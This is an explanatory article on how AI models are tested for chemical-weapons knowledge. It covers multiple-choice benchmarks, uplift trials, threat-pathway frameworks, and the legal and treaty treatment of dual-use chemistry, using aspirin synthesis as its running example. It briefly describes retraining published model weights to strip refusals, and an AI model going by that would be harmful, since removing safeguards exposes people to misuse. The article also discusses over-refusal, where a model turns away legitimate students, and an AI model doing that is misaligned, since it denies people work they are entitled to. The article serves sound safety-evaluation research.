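# Testing AI models for dual-use chemical knowledge, and why it is hard to separate from chemistry teaching

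## What does it mean to test a model for chemical threat knowledge?

AI developers and government bodies test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find out whether they could help someone make a chemical weapon. Some tests are sets of exam questions. Others have people use the model for several hours, or give the model software and a task. Universities teach and factories use most of what a weapon-maker would have to learn, so a high score on any of these tests may mean that a model is dangerous or only that it is good at chemistry.

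Suppose a student has made aspirin in a teaching laboratory and the solid has come out clumped and off-white. She asks a chatbot how to get a purer product. The standard method, found in any first-year manual, is to dissolve the solid in a little hot solvent, cool the solution slowly so that crystals form and the impurities stay in the liquid, then filter and dry the crystals and check their melting point. Someone who has a different solid and intends harm asks the same question. The right answer is the same, because it depends on how solids dissolve and crystallise. Since neither person has to name the product, a model trained to refuse the question would also refuse the student, and a model that answers it would answer both.

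Knowledge that serves both legitimate work and deliberate harm is called dual-use knowledge. Toxic chemicals can also serve both, so the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, classifies them as weapons largely by their intended purpose (its "general purpose criterion"). In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), Amazon acknowledges that models can speed up harmless laboratory work and also lower the barrier to misuse.

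Testers usually start from a threat pathway, the sequence of broad stages an attacker would have to complete. A common version has five stages: planning, acquisition, production, weaponisation and delivery. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) uses eight, splitting up planning and adding the attacker's own protection and evasion of defences. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Step-level knowledge is the detailed knowledge needed to complete one stage. For example, it takes step-level knowledge to purify a particular product and notice when the purification has gone wrong, though anyone can guess that a chemist has to purify it.

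Some of that knowledge is tacit, meaning practical skill and judgement that people learn by doing and that written instructions leave out. *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025) lists fine points of procedure, troubleshooting, and the ability to anticipate problems from experience. It also mentions seasonal changes in laboratory air, which chemists seldom control for and share only privately, if at all. A student reads "cool slowly" in the aspirin manual, but she learns how slowly, and when to give up on a batch, from whoever is standing next to her.

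### Four things a test can measure

"Is this model dangerous?" is too loose a question to put to a test. Testers measure at least four different things:

- what a model knows, in the plain sense that it reliably produces the right answer to a question;
- what it is willing to say, which includes refusing harmful requests and also answering harmless ones that look alarming;
- how much it helps a person, or uplift: how much better someone does with the model than with other available tools, such as a search engine;
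- what it can do with tools, when someone connects it to software, web search or laboratory equipment and sets it a task of many steps.

Uplift is the only one of the four that cannot be measured without human participants. For the chemical part of their study, Gupta and colleagues define a non-expert as someone who has passed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but has not finished a degree in it. The student in the aspirin example fits this definition, which the study uses to represent a novice attacker.

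Tool use raises a separate concern. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that the distinctive danger comes less from technical knowledge than from combining knowledge, planning, procurement and physical execution in one automated system.

An invented model, Retort, shows how much the four measurements can differ. It scores 80% on a multiple-choice test of dual-use chemistry, where chemists score 45%. When someone asks it directly for harmful help, it refuses 95% of the time. Novices who plan with it for a day do no better than novices with a search engine, because they don't know what to ask and can't spot the one wrong sentence in a long answer. When it is given control of laboratory software and told to plan and run a preparation of aspirin, it finishes one run in ten, because an early mistake spoils the rest. Readers would judge Retort dangerous from the multiple-choice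 score alone and safe from the refusal rate alone.

Suppose the developer publishes Retort's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and a stranger retrains it to stop refusing. Refusals drop from 95 in 100 to 5, but the knowledge score hardly changes. Someone would have to run the trial again to find out whether novices now do better, because the refusals may never have been what held them back.

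Real models' results vary in the same way. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with openly published weights and groups its evidence on biological weapons into these four categories. Among 13 such models, Beam ranked first on a test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens (61%), second at refusing high-risk biological requests (64.6%) and eleventh on a DNA-design task with software tools. In a planning trial with novices, nine of the ten who used Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten who used a rival model, so the trial could barely distinguish the two models. For chemical weapons, the corresponding section gives scores from a single benchmark, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

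Both tests also mix what a model knows with how willing it is to answer. The pathogen test counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so it understates what a cautious model knows. The refusal test counts any substantive answer as compliance, even a wrong one, so a model that answers willingly but knows little can look dangerous. Reflection AI measured the effect of counting refusals as errors on another of its biology tests, where Beam's accuracy was 37.9% with refusals counted as errors and 39.8% with them excluded. The difference is small, but Beam refused only about one question in twenty on that test.

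### How the written tests work

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of marking them. Most benchmarks of hazardous knowledge use multiple choice, because a computer can mark it in minutes. The best-known public one comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, and has 4,157 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry (the chemical part is WMDP-Chem). The model doesn't write anything. The tester feeds in the question $x$ with its options and takes the letter to which the model gives the highest probability:

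$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} p(\ell \mid x)$$

Random guessing scores 25%. Because the model produces no text, it cannot refuse in words, so the score measures knowledge about as directly as a written test can. Some newer biology tests use stricter scoring. They list four to ten statements, any number of which may be true, and give credit only for picking out exactly the true ones. Random guessing would succeed on average once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten.

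Open-ended questions are a harder test than multiple choice because the model must produce an answer rather than pick one. *ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) has 203 open-ended questions in ordinary chemistry, mainly organic. Where the answer is a molecule, software checks whether the model's structure matches the reference. Where it is prose, a second language model marks it against a reference answer. This format is more realistic, but the second model can mark answers wrongly. A correct final answer also does not show that the reasoning was sound. *From Answers to States* (2026) uses fixed rules to check the intermediate steps of ordinary chemistry problems, and leading models often set out their reasoning neatly but get the chemistry in those steps wrong.

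Li and colleagues point out that a model with a low score on their test probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score isn't necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the right sequence of steps. The test is therefore good at identifying weak models that are unlikely to help an attacker, but fewer models will score low enough as they improve.

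Testers interpret a model's score by comparing it with an expert baseline, the score that human specialists get on the same questions. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives the example of GPQA, a set of science questions written by PhD-level experts. The experts' baseline was 70%, GPT-4 got 39% in 2023, and GPT-5.2 got 92% two years later. But studies differ in whom they count as experts and how they test them. Hu and colleagues use the term for chemistry majors at top-ranked universities, who would count as novices in some other studies. In a molecular biology test that Reflection AI used, each biologist answered only the questions that matched their own field, and 33% was enough to beat the median. The baseline also depends on what the humans may consult, so "better than experts" may only mean better than experts working without reference materials. Hu and colleagues included some simple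 naming questions on which, they note, people with databases and drawing software get nearly everything right, while models scored between 44.5% and 78.8%.

The other method is the proxy benchmark, which tests knowledge close to the dangerous knowledge so that the test does not spread it. Li and colleagues built theirs from questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the knowledge they wanted to measure. If the dangerous knowledge were how to make aspirin, a precursor question might cover the general reaction type that a chemist learns first, a neighbour question how to make a related painkiller, and a component question a single operation such as checking purity. For chemistry, they collected questions close to the limit of what they thought too sensitive to publish.

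Li and colleagues had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive, and they used these to check privately whether the public questions were a good proxy for hazardous knowledge. Two models got similar scores on both sets, which is decent evidence that the proxy works for biology. For chemistry, the worry is that questions considered safe to publish are, by construction, closer to ordinary coursework, so a good chemistry student will do well on them.

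### Why testers keep questions secret

Testers can publish proxy questions, but many still prefer not to. A question about a dangerous step, printed with its correct answer, gives a little instruction, and a few hundred of them in order would start to look like a manual. Li and colleagues removed questions that specialists flagged as sensitive, had two more specialists check each biology and chemistry question, and took legal advice on American export controls. Reflection AI left several key items out of the marking scheme for its human trial because an attacker might have learned something from the scheme. Meta, in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), used public tests alongside private ones, some for dual-use capabilities and some for high-risk workflows or deliberate proxies for them.

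Another reason is that models learn from the public web, so a published question may appear in the training data with its answer, and the score then measures memory.

When a test is private, outsiders can't check whether it separates threat knowledge from general chemistry, or whether two developers' scores are comparable. Li and colleagues published WMDP partly for this reason. They argued that private tests cover only a few specific pathways to misuse and hold back research on reducing the risk.

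### How good models already are at ordinary chemistry

Testing for chemical threat knowledge is pressing because models have become good at the chemistry that nobody wants to withhold. An early sign came from ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 questions on which Kevin Jablonka of Jena and his collaborators compared 31 models with 19 chemists. Chemistry World reported that the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored twice as high as the top human. Newer models have long since overtaken those, and ChemBench is now dated, but some of its questions have been reused for a different purpose. Jablonka's team wanted better tools for chemists and treated poor answers on chemical safety as a weakness to fix. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) later used ChemBench's toxicity and safety questions to measure dual-use knowledge, treating higher accuracy as higher risk.

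The most recent evidence comes from MedChemBench, a drug research benchmark that OpenAI introduced in November 2026 in *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* Its 99 problems are drawn from 117 papers and patents. In most problems, the model receives what a research team knew at some point in a project (the biological target, the compounds so far, some results) and has to work out what the team found later. OpenAI marks how well the model reconstructs molecular structures, explains evidence, ranks and selects compounds, and predicts measured properties. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2%.

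GPT-6 Astra scored 83.3% overall, but it earned 95.4% of the credit for structures and only about half for selecting compounds and predicting numbers, where a working chemist would most want help. OpenAI cautions that the results do not establish whether models can discover drugs or improve laboratory decisions. It also says that the models may have seen the published sources in training, and that each response was a single attempt without tools or new experiments. All eleven models tested were OpenAI's, and the announcement includes no score for human chemists.

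In the same month, Hu and colleagues reported much weaker results on ChemInsight, with their best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scoring 27.8% against 36.3% for human experts. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because ChemInsight uses different questions and covers older models. It also attributes about 82% of the variance between models to one weakness, reading and writing SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of text. Newer models have improved at precisely this kind of structure handling. For example, one MedChemBench problem requires assembling a molecule with an 18-atom ring from supplied parts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all ten attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

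Somewhat older models have already done useful work when connected to lab equipment. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes a welcome example from ordinary pharmaceutical chemistry, in which GPT-5.4, working with a system called Maria from the company Molecule.one, found an additive that raised the yield for over 80% of the starting materials tested.

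These results make it harder to assume that a model will fail on a dual-use question because the chemistry is too difficult for it. They don't measure threat knowledge, however, and a drug-discovery score doesn't measure whether a model would help an attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that general-purpose AI systems can already provide detailed information relevant to developing chemical weapons, but it treats how much this adds to the overall risk as substantially uncertain.

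## Why does the same chemistry serve teaching, industry and weapons?

Chemistry courses teach laboratory operations, and students make particular products mostly for practice. Little of what they learn by making aspirin, for example, is specific to aspirin. Instructors choose it because the materials are cheap and fairly safe, the reaction finishes within one session, and students have to carry out most of the basic operations in an order they will use again.

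### What a student learns by making aspirin

She starts by choosing a method. Aspirin is salicylic acid with a small group of atoms, an acetyl group, attached. Two common reagents can attach it, acetic anhydride and acetyl chloride, and teaching manuals prefer the anhydride because the chloride gives off a corrosive gas. She learns to compare published methods by cost, hazard and by-products, a skill she can use elsewhere because every preparation involves the same trade-offs. She also learns a reaction type, which chemists use to add acetyl groups to many other molecules. Chemistry has to be taught by reaction type because there are too many possible products to cover one at a time. Alampara and colleagues cite a calculation in which one reaction type and a few hundred building blocks give tens of thousands of possible products, and five reaction types give about $10^{22}$.

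Obtaining the materials takes more work than she sees. A technician has put the bottles out, but somebody first had to choose a grade of purity, find a supplier, arrange storage and fill in forms. Even this harmless practical uses acetic anhydride, and governments monitor trade in it under a United Nations drugs treaty because it is also used to make illegal drugs. At this stage people learn to read catalogues, labels and regulations, which have much the same format for every chemical.

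Then she runs the reaction. She mixes the two materials with a few drops of strong acid, warms the flask in a water bath for about a quarter of an hour, and adds water to destroy the leftover anhydride. She is learning to measure, to control temperature, to judge when a reaction has finished and to stop it safely. She also learns to work out how well it went. Each molecule of salicylic acid (relative mass 138) can become one molecule of aspirin (relative mass 180), so 2.0 grams of the first can give at most $2.0 \times 180/138 \approx 2.6$ grams of the second. If she ends up with 1.9 grams, then

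$$\text{yield} = \frac{\text{mass obtained}}{\text{largest mass possible}} = \frac{1.9}{2.6} \approx 73\%$$

The same sum works for any reaction once she has changed the masses.

She purifies the solid by recrystallisation, the dissolving and cooling that she asked the chatbot about. She needs a solvent that dissolves the product well when hot and badly when cold. Chemists choose one by trying several on a pinch of material, and this skill transfers to other materials. One precaution is specific to aspirin. She shouldn't leave it in hot water for long because it slowly breaks down.

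To check what she has made, she measures the melting point, which for aspirin is about 135 °C. Pure solids melt sharply and impure ones melt lower and over a wider range, so she can use the reading to judge purity as well as identity. A drop of iron(III) chloride solution turns purple if unreacted salicylic acid remains. In a better-equipped laboratory she would also compare the product's spectrum with a reference. The colour test works only for some families of molecule, but melting points and spectra are useful for nearly every organic solid. She also learns a still more general habit of checking what the flask contains instead of assuming it is what she meant to make.

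Scaling up usually comes later, in a chemical engineering course. A factory can't make aspirin by following the student's instructions with every number multiplied by 100,000. Many reactions give off heat, the heat escapes through the walls of the vessel, and for a vessel of width $L$,

$$\frac{\text{surface}}{\text{volume}} \propto \frac{L^2}{L^3} = \frac{1}{L}$$

A vessel ten times as wide holds a thousand times as much but has a tenth of the wall area per litre. Engineers therefore learn to calculate heat flow, mixing and the consequences of a failed cooling pump. Those calculations are the same for aspirin and paint, apart from the physical properties used as inputs.

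A weapon-maker needs these general skills, but they are not sufficient. Aspirin synthesis can succeed despite mistakes, but other products decompose, fail to crystallise or react with air. Each has particular difficulties that a chemist must either discover or already know about from step-level knowledge. A first-year practical also does not prepare anyone to work with a substance that could kill them through a small leak. Past weapons programmes struggled with practical skills that their documents did not record.

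### Why the content does not reveal the purpose

One reason is that the same laboratory operations apply to many different products, as the student's question about purification shows. Questions about yield or heat flow can also often be asked in full without naming the product.

The name of a chemical is only a limited guide to why someone is asking about it, because some very toxic chemicals have large lawful industries. Armies used chlorine and phosgene as weapons in the First World War. Today water companies disinfect drinking water with chlorine, and manufacturers use phosgene to make the foam in mattresses and the tough clear plastic in safety glasses. Thousands of people therefore need to know how these chemicals behave, how to store them and what to do about a leak. An engineer at a plastics plant may routinely ask questions that would look alarming in another setting.

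Safety teaching adds a further difficulty because nobody can warn people about a danger without describing it. Every supplier of a hazardous chemical has to provide a safety data sheet, a standard document that covers toxicity, stability and which substances to keep the chemical away from. Household products carry shorter versions of the same warnings. Alampara and colleagues use bleach to show why "dangerous chemical knowledge" is hard to define. They point out that bleach seems benign but becomes hazardous when someone combines it with the wrong thing or misuses it. Without the knowledge of what not to mix with bleach, more people would have accidents. For the same reason, one team could use ChemBench's safety questions to measure a model's usefulness and another could use them to measure its danger.

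Chemists who design medicines train programs to predict toxicity so that they can avoid it. In a review, Alampara and colleagues describe an experiment in which Urbina and co-workers changed only the scoring of one such program, MegaSyn, so that it preferred toxic molecules. The program then proposed known nerve agents, among other compounds. Alampara and colleagues add that making such compounds would still take expertise, controlled materials and specialised equipment beyond the reach of most groups outside governments, so the experiment shows that the method is dual-use but does not provide a complete route to a weapon.

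Finally, the wording of a question only sometimes shows why someone is asking it. People can also do harm without intending to. Alampara and colleagues contrast the malicious user with a chemistry undergraduate who doesn't realise that an answer is dangerous, or can't tell that the model has made it up. The two may type the same question, although the undergraduate needs a fuller answer with better warnings and the malicious user should get no answer. Many undergraduates use these models. The same review reports an analysis by Handa and co-workers of more than 570,000 conversations, across all subjects, between people with university affiliations and the chatbot Claude. About 39% concerned preparing learning materials and about 34% concerned solving academic problems.

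The content of a request still has some value as evidence. A request that names a recognised warfare agent and asks how to produce it has few innocent explanations, and a filter can reasonably treat it differently from a question about aspirin. It is harder to judge the much larger number of questions that name no chemical, or name one that industry buys by the tonne.

### Where the overlap thins

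The overlap is greatest at the production stage and shrinks later in the threat pathway. Weaponisation means putting a chemical into a form that an attacker can store and release, and delivery means getting it to the intended victims. No university offers a degree in either, and very few civilian jobs require the whole of either task. If the overlap does shrink at these stages, questions about them should separate threat knowledge from ordinary chemistry better than questions about purification do.

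Several lawful fields complicate the claim. Aerosol scientists, who study fine droplets and particles suspended in air, design asthma inhalers, improve fuel injection and track air pollution. Agricultural engineers study how sprays settle on crops or drift away from them. Formulation chemists keep medicines and pesticides stable on the shelf. Emergency planners model how a gas cloud would travel from a damaged factory to decide whom to evacuate. Military and civil defence laboratories test masks, filters and detectors against the agents themselves. Scientists in most of these fields publish freely, and their journals contain a good part of the late-stage science.

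But these fields have different purposes from an attacker's. The inhaler's designer wants a measured dose to reach one willing patient, the agricultural engineer wants the spray to stay on the field, and the planner wants to know where people will be safe. An attacker would have to borrow from several of these fields, adapt what they borrowed to a different substance and a hostile aim, and make the combination work. Almost no civilian work combines the fields in this way except defensive research, which is a small and partly secret field.

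The claim therefore holds only in a weaker form. The component sciences of weaponisation and delivery are as dual-use as organic chemistry, so a question about one of them gives little evidence of purpose, much less than a question about combining them. Testers are least willing to publish questions about the combination, and few specialists are available to write them or check the answers. A public test will therefore tend to focus on the part of the pathway that overlaps most with legitimate chemistry.

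### How the Chemical Weapons Convention deals with purpose

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention faced the same problem with substances rather than text, so Article II defines a chemical weapon mainly by its intended use. If they had relied on a list of forbidden chemicals, industry would have objected to including chlorine, and a state could have evaded the list by inventing a new chemical.

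The Convention defines a "toxic chemical" as any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals, regardless of its origin or how it is made. The definition sets no minimum toxicity, so on a literal reading aspirin qualifies, since an overdose can kill. Under the general purpose criterion, every toxic chemical and every precursor (a chemical that takes part in making one) counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a purpose the Convention permits and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. Separate clauses cover munitions and devices specifically designed to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals, and equipment designed for use directly with those munitions and devices.

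The condition about types and quantities means that inspectors don't have to take a holder's word for what its chemicals are for. A month's supply of chlorine fits a small water company's stated purpose of treating water, but a fifty-year supply, with no customers to explain it, would give an inspector reason to doubt that purpose. Equipment and accounts can also provide evidence of what the chemicals are for.

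A chatbot's developer has much less evidence of purpose. A question usually comes without a chemical stock, a customer list or a delivery record, and an answer has no physical quantity that could look excessive for research. The general purpose criterion shows that a purpose-based rule can work, but also that it needs evidence a single message seldom provides. The criterion governs chemicals and devices, not knowledge. The Convention covers knowledge only indirectly, through Article I, in which states promise never to assist or encourage anyone, in any way, to do what the treaty prohibits.

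The Convention's lists of chemicals, known as schedules, are used for inspection. They set out which chemicals governments must declare and which facilities the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's oversight body in The Hague, may visit routinely. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have been used as weapons, or could be, and have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry makes in modest amounts. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large amounts, such as phosgene. Unlike the general criterion, the schedules give factory managers a clear, checkable duty that they can follow without having to judge intent.

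The schedules also omit some chemicals that have been used as weapons. Chlorine is on none of them, although OPCW investigators have found that attackers used it in Syria. A family of nerve agents became notorious after a poisoning in Salisbury, England, in 2018, but states didn't add such agents to Schedule 1 until 2019. They were already illegal as weapons, because the general purpose criterion also covers unlisted chemicals. Schedule 1 also includes some chemicals with peaceful uses, such as a nitrogen mustard that doctors have used against cancer since the 1940s, and saxitoxin, a natural poison that food laboratories need as a reference when they test shellfish.

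A developer who used the schedules as a list of forbidden words would make the same mistakes. The filter would let through questions about chlorine and block a cancer pharmacist's. Aspirin is not on any schedule, but the treaty requires large producers of unscheduled organic chemicals like it to be declared, because equipment that makes one product can often make another.

### How American law treats teaching

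American export controls cover technical information as well as goods. Telling a foreign student about a controlled process can count as an export, even if the conversation takes place in the United States. If applied strictly, this rule would make university science unworkable.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, avoids this with exclusions in its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. The rules do not cover information that an academic institution releases through instruction in a catalogue course or its associated teaching laboratory. They also exclude published information, which is anything available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, whether in a library, at an open conference or on a website. Results of fundamental research are excluded if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to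 do so, but the controls apply again if the researchers decide to keep them private. Most patents are also excluded. In an example from a BIS brochure, a teacher needs no licence for a graduate course on designing and manufacturing very fast integrated circuits, even though many of the students are foreign.

The classroom exclusion depends very little on how sensitive the lesson is. The SUNY Research Foundation's *Export Control Exclusions and Exceptions* tells university staff that the Commerce rule depends on the venue, and that it may no longer apply if someone shares the same information with a foreign national outside class.

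The State Department controls arms exports, including chemical warfare agents, and applies a different test, based on subject matter. In the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the definition of controlled "technical data" excludes information in the public domain and general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles commonly taught in schools, colleges and universities. This comfortably protects the aspirin practical, since recrystallisation is so commonly taught. But the test relies on what teachers ordinarily teach and provides no independent way to tell safe principles from dangerous ones.

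Even the Commerce rules sometimes depend on what published information contains. They still control two kinds of published material: certain encryption software, and computer files posted online that are ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer to make a firearm or its main parts. The firearm exception depends on how little the user still has to do. Using such a file takes almost none of the skill that a reader of a metalworking textbook would need. BIS has written no equivalent exception for chemistry, where someone still has to carry out a published procedure by hand.

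Purpose does matter in the rules on what people do with the information. BIS requires a licence for any controlled item that the exporter knows will be used to develop or produce chemical weapons, under its *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*. BIS clarified in a later rule that its limits on the activities of Americans apply even when the items involved are otherwise outside the export rules. Those limits therefore cover an American who knowingly supports a chemical weapons programme, even if all the information came from a textbook.

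Criminal law relies on the teacher's state of mind. Section 842(p) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, makes it an offence in two cases to teach or demonstrate how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information about making or using one. In one, the teacher intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence, and need not know who will receive it. In the other, the teacher tells a particular person while knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime. Under the law, weapons of mass destruction include weapons made to kill or seriously injure by spreading toxic chemicals or their precursors, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*.

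The prohibited content is very broad. It includes information that pertains "in whole or in part" to manufacture, which, read literally, could cover a lesson on purification. The mental element protects lecturers from prosecution. A lecturer who explains recrystallisation to two hundred students neither intends harm nor knows of anyone who does. If one of those students then describes a planned attack and asks for the explanation again, repeating it could be a crime.

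Congress created the offence in 1999 after several years of argument. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* attributes part of the delay to free-speech concerns, and notes that the Justice Department had found such instructions already easy to obtain. A ban on the content alone would have applied to libraries and done little to stop attackers.

Both bodies of law thus leave ordinary teaching alone and apply to known or intended misuse. They suit people who can learn about each other's intentions. A lecturer meets the same students for months and may hear about a plan, and a company can ask a customer what an order is for. A chatbot may see only one message from a stranger. Developers have built filters that try to judge a user's purpose from a conversation, but these usually have less information than the teachers for whom the law was written.

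### How chemists teach about misuse

Since educators can't remove the dual-use parts of chemistry without removing most of the subject, they have tried to influence how chemists behave. The best-known attempt is the Hague Ethical Guidelines, which an international group of chemists drew up in 2015 with the OPCW's support. Their central principle is that chemistry should benefit humankind and protect the environment. Under the guidelines, teachers, practising chemists and policymakers should know that chemicals have multiple uses, including as weapons, and should work against misuse. The guidelines are not binding, and their drafters intended universities, companies and professional societies to build them into their own codes. The American Chemical Society helped an international group do this in the Global Chemists' Code of Ethics in 2016.

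The OPCW has an Advisory Board on Education and Outreach, and has worked with the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry on teaching materials about the multiple uses of chemicals. Students might study the helpful and harmful uses of one substance, or debate how a chemist should respond to an unusual order. The aim is to help them recognise misuse. These lessons make the dual-use character of chemistry more visible to students, whereas a model developer might initially want to hide it.

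The organisation also teaches chemistry. Its Associate Programme gives chemists and engineers, mainly from developing countries, training in the chemical industry, including time at working plants, and it runs courses in analysing and identifying chemicals. This follows from Article XI of the Convention, which protects the exchange of chemicals, equipment and scientific information for permitted purposes. The body responsible for preventing chemical weapons has therefore decided that teaching production and analysis skills to people it has selected is worth the risk.

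Ethics teaching does little to stop someone who already means harm. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that released nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had university-trained chemists among its members. The Hague guidelines partly address this by also requiring supervisors to make sure that the people working under them don't use chemicals, equipment or facilities for harmful ends. In the aspirin laboratory, that means a locked stockroom, a record of what leaves it, and an instructor who notices when a student is making something other than aspirin.

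## Why divide the threat pathway into steps, and what do step scores add up to?

The main reason to measure the threat pathway step by step is that a single score for chemistry can't show which precaution a model has weakened. In the aspirin laboratory, the stockroom lock and the instructor are precautions at different stages of the work. A chatbot that explains why the crystals came out off-white makes the student less dependent on the instructor, but it doesn't give the student access to the stockroom.

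An overall score can also be falsely reassuring. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, imagine a model that fails three quarters of the questions on practical know-how but gets right the quarter that together explain one weapons task fairly completely. A score can exaggerate a model's progress too, if ten or twenty questions all depend on one underlying skill, such as reading SMILES in ordinary chemistry. A model that acquires the skill improves on all of them at once, and its score jumps as if it had learned ten or twenty things.

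Dividing the pathway into steps also helps developers target safeguards. They have to describe what a model should refuse, and "dangerous chemistry" is too broad a description because it covers much of a chemistry degree. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that if one capability makes a whole pathway possible, developers can concentrate their safeguards on it. After the study by Gupta and colleagues, Amazon similarly trained the model not to give the kinds of help that had raised the scores, then repeated the tests.

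This works only if the tester says which barrier a test is about. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, includes sample wording in which a developer assumes that specialised laboratory technique stops many novices, infers that PhD-level advice on technique would be worrying, and then introduces a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A reader who thinks novices mostly fail for some other reason can give the test less weight.

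### Three ways to divide the pathway

Testers disagree about what a step is. Stewart (2024), in *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs*, divides the help a model could give into steps, whatever the weapon. Gupta and colleagues divide an attack plan, and Ackerman and colleagues divide the questions an attacker might ask about bacterial weapons.

| Framework | Smallest unit | Main divisions | Who judges |
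|---|---|---|---|
| Stewart | A kind of help | Brainstorming a process; technical assistance; simulation code; designing parts; sending parts for manufacture | An evaluator, with a list of guiding questions and no scores |
| Gupta and colleagues | One stage of a written plan | Choice of domain, agent and target; resource acquisition; production; weaponisation; deployment; protection and evasion | Separate technical and operational experts, who don't know whether the planner used a model |
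| Ackerman and colleagues | A question filed under a task | Choice of weapon, target and agent; acquisition; production; weaponisation; delivery; attack enhancement; operational security | Experts choose the tasks; experts and non-experts write the questions |

Stewart's framework separates the kinds of help a chatbot could give. With aspirin, for example, it could outline a way to make the drug, diagnose a bad batch, simulate the cooling of a large tank, design a stirrer for the tank, or order the stirrer from a workshop. For each, an evaluator would ask whether the model can do it, whether it adds anything to what is already online, and whether preventing it would be proportionate, legally required and practical. Stewart concludes that stopping models from outlining a process would usually be disproportionate, since books and websites already do so. He is more concerned about diagnosis,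 partly because it may convey tacit knowledge and partly because export controls already cover technical assistance with weapons-related and dual-use technology. He treats the design and manufacture of parts as future risks. His framework is a checklist, so it doesn't produce scores that testers could add up.

Gupta and colleagues gave participants the weapon type, agent and target, so each person planned only the remaining stages. Technical experts scored each stage for accuracy, completeness and probability of success. Operational experts estimated whether the plotter would carry out the non-scientific side of each stage, and whether the authorities would intervene first. Both groups then estimated the whole plan's chance of success.

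Ackerman and colleagues go into the most detail, with nine categories, 27 elements, 117 tasks and 1,361 usable questions. Ten biosecurity specialists drew up the tasks. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology then wrote the questions. The non-experts were included because an attacker may be a beginner. Ackerman and colleagues leave scoring to later papers. They call the framework a schema rather than a chain because their experts thought that real attempts would loop back and branch.

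The last two frameworks resemble each other partly because they share authors, so the resemblance is weak evidence that either divides the pathway at its natural points. Ackerman's elements for choosing a target and avoiding the police would need little change for chemistry. But the framework would need new elements for obtaining ingredients, running a reaction and scaling it up, because bacteria multiply from a small sample, while a chemist has to buy or make the full amount of a chemical.

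### Multiplying the steps

Suppose that testers have settled on $n$ steps, and that $p_i$ is the chance of completing step $i$ for someone who has completed all the earlier ones. If every step is necessary, the chance of completing the whole pathway is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

If a pathway has five steps, each with an invented 0.5 chance of success, the whole pathway succeeds about 3% of the time ($0.5^5$). A model that raises one step to 0.9 brings the total to 5.6%, and a model that raises all five to 0.7 brings it to about 17%. Most of that difference comes from the second model's larger total improvement, which is 1.0 across the five steps compared with 0.4 for the first. If the first model's gain were spread evenly, every step would be at 0.58 and the total would be 6.6%, only slightly more than 5.6%.

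Averaging the step scores can rank models in the wrong order. A model that gives its user a 90% chance of success on four steps and 5% on the fifth averages 73%, but the user completes the whole pathway 3% of the time. A model that gives its user a 70% chance on every step has a lower average, but its user completes the pathway 17% of the time.

The total can never exceed the score of the weakest step. If one of five steps stays at 0.05, even perfect advice on the other four cannot raise the total above 0.05. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) apply this to biological weapons in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Language models help mostly with planning and design, while the other stages depend more on materials, equipment and manual skill. They regard this as only temporarily reassuring, since laboratory automation could turn some physical barriers into problems of information.

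The number of steps also affects who is likely to succeed. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled this for biological attacks, with many weak actors and a few powerful ones. Suppose a hundred amateurs each have a 0.5 chance of completing each step, and one professional team has a 0.95 chance. Over ten steps, the expected number of successes is 0.1 for the amateurs combined and 0.6 for the team. Over three steps, it is 12.5 for the amateurs and 0.86 for the team. According to *Who Should We Fear More*, weaker actors can quickly overtake stronger ones as the likely source of an attack when the number of necessary steps falls. A step that a model makes nearly certain to succeed barely lowers the overall chance of success, so *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which concerns a protein-design model, treats making several steps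 easier as shortening the chain.

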